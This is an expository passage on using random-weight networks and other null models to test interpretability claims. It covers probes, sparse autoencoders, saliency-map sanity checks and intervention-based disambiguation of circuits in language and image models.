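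Its own example is a BERT model with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlated at p < 0.05 with whether a review was positive or negative. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the activations also beat chance, which is harder to dismiss. A random network still gives each word its own activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words such as "awful". The probe finds real information, but the network hasn't learned anything about sentiment.

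Comparing a trained network with random ones separates these possibilities. The researcher applies the same method to B networks with the same architecture and random weights, then calculates p as in a permutation test, with the probe's score in place of the correlation. The paper reports three such tests, each with 100 random networks:

| Information sought | Comparison with chance | Comparison with random networks |
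|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in BERT | Every layer much better | No layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech in BERT | Larger effects | Only the middle layers better |
| Coordinates of places in Pythia | Much better from the first layer | Clearly better by the final layers |

In the last test, the random networks kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and had random weights only in the later layers. A probe explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38% from the activations after the random layers. Because the embeddings were also a product of training, the test measures what the later layers add.

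In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for versions of those models with random weights. In the largest model, explanations of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores dropped almost to chance. The explanations of random networks thus depended on each token having a consistent vector.

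Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range. The standard scores did not reflect this difference. In smaller models, though, random versions scored lower than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores could separate trained single-layer networks from random ones.

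### What a random network can and can't rule out

The main objection to random networks as a null model is that a method may give the same result for a trained and a random network because that result is correct for both. The dispute began with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks that had random weights or had trained on shuffled labels. One method, guided backpropagation, failed the test because its maps hardly differed between the networks.

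*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a handwritten digit is often the only object in its picture. A good map for the trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may respond to it too. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the check because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one.

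A simpler method also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld suggested that the check may be too weak to show which method is better. For language models, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a contrast with tasks whose answer a probe can't read directly from the tokens. It also acknowledges that a trained layer may contain information about parts of speech even if it does no better than a random one, because comparing the two only measures how much the trained network adds.

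In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) makes a more general case for this kind of comparison. He estimates that circular reasoning that presents existing knowledge as discovery may have affected more than three thousand studies in a decade, and he recommends testing new claims against a benchmark model that contains what researchers already know. A random network is such a benchmark because it captures structure that comes from the input and the architecture.

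The conclusion depends on which baseline the trained network is compared with. Heap and colleagues found that random networks whose weights had the same overall size as the trained weights resembled the trained networks more closely than networks at initialisation did. Randomising one block, rotating the activations or using a half-trained checkpoint would each test something different. A trained network also differs from a random one in almost every respect, so a significant difference between them shows that training mattered, but not that it produced the proposed mechanism.

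In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but randomised part of the sparse autoencoder. They report that the partly random autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones in explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), in finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and in making targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72).

In one of the baselines, features described as "near random" could still have learned a great deal. This baseline lets each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit can have a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction. For comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size used for one of the models, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The versions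 with completely fixed directions or fixed activation patterns are the stricter controls.

Korznikov and colleagues avoid this difficulty in another experiment, which uses artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. This is direct evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, at least in data with this artificial structure.

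The computation a null model needs depends on what has to be repeated. Rotating activations or shuffling labels takes little, but each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, but a researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the strictest common correction for multiple tests needs p ≤ 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random networks. If the random networks vary a lot among themselves, a non-significant result is weak evidence of no difference.

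### Explanations as statistical estimates

Random baselines are only part of the proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, estimated from a limited number of runs. The researcher specifies a set of questions about the network, the kinds of explanation allowed and a measure of error. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest

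L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e),

where D is the error on one question. Researchers should report how large this error remains, how much the explanation changes with new prompts or seeds, and which null models it beats. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

Even with unlimited data, several explanations may have the same lowest error. The paper gives a small example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output correct. A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour could therefore report either one. Repeated runs, new samples of X or a comparison with random networks would not reveal that the other unit works equally well.

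Intervening on each unit resolves the ambiguity. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network's output becomes 1, but a circuit containing only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so the explanation must include both. In a large network, alternative pathways may operate only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would tell them apart.
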